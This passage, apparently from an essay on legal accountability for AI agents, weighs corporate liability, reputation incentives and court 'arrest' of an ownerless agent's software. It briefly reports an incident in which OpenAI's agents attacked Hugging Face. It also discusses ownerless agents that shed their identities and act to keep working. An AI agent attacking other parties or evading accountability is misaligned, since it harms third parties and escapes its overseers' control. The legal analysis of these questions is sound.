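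The simpler view works only if there is someone to penalise. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the attack could eventually be traced to OpenAI, as Hadfield and colleagues note. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) accepts that company liability can handle such a case, but not one involving an agent without an owner. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute, but people without that commitment see the same gap. Seán Boddy and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), describe harm by agents whose principal is hidden or doesn't exist.

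Kaal's incentive would not work on all of those agents. An agent that can easily drop its name and start again loses little from a bad record. The argument fits best where an agent has a lasting, registered identity and acts to keep working, but most such agents will have an owner whom a court can penalise instead. The incentive is therefore most useful in cases such as a registered agent whose owner has died or gone bankrupt. A court might "arrest" that agent's software, as Leibo and colleagues suggest by analogy with ships, and Kaal's argument is a reason to set an end date for the arrest and keep the agent's record intact until then.

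The purchasing office is backed by a solvent city, knows its supplier and can cancel the system's key, so it should put its incentives in the software contract. There is no evidence that the system values a reputation.
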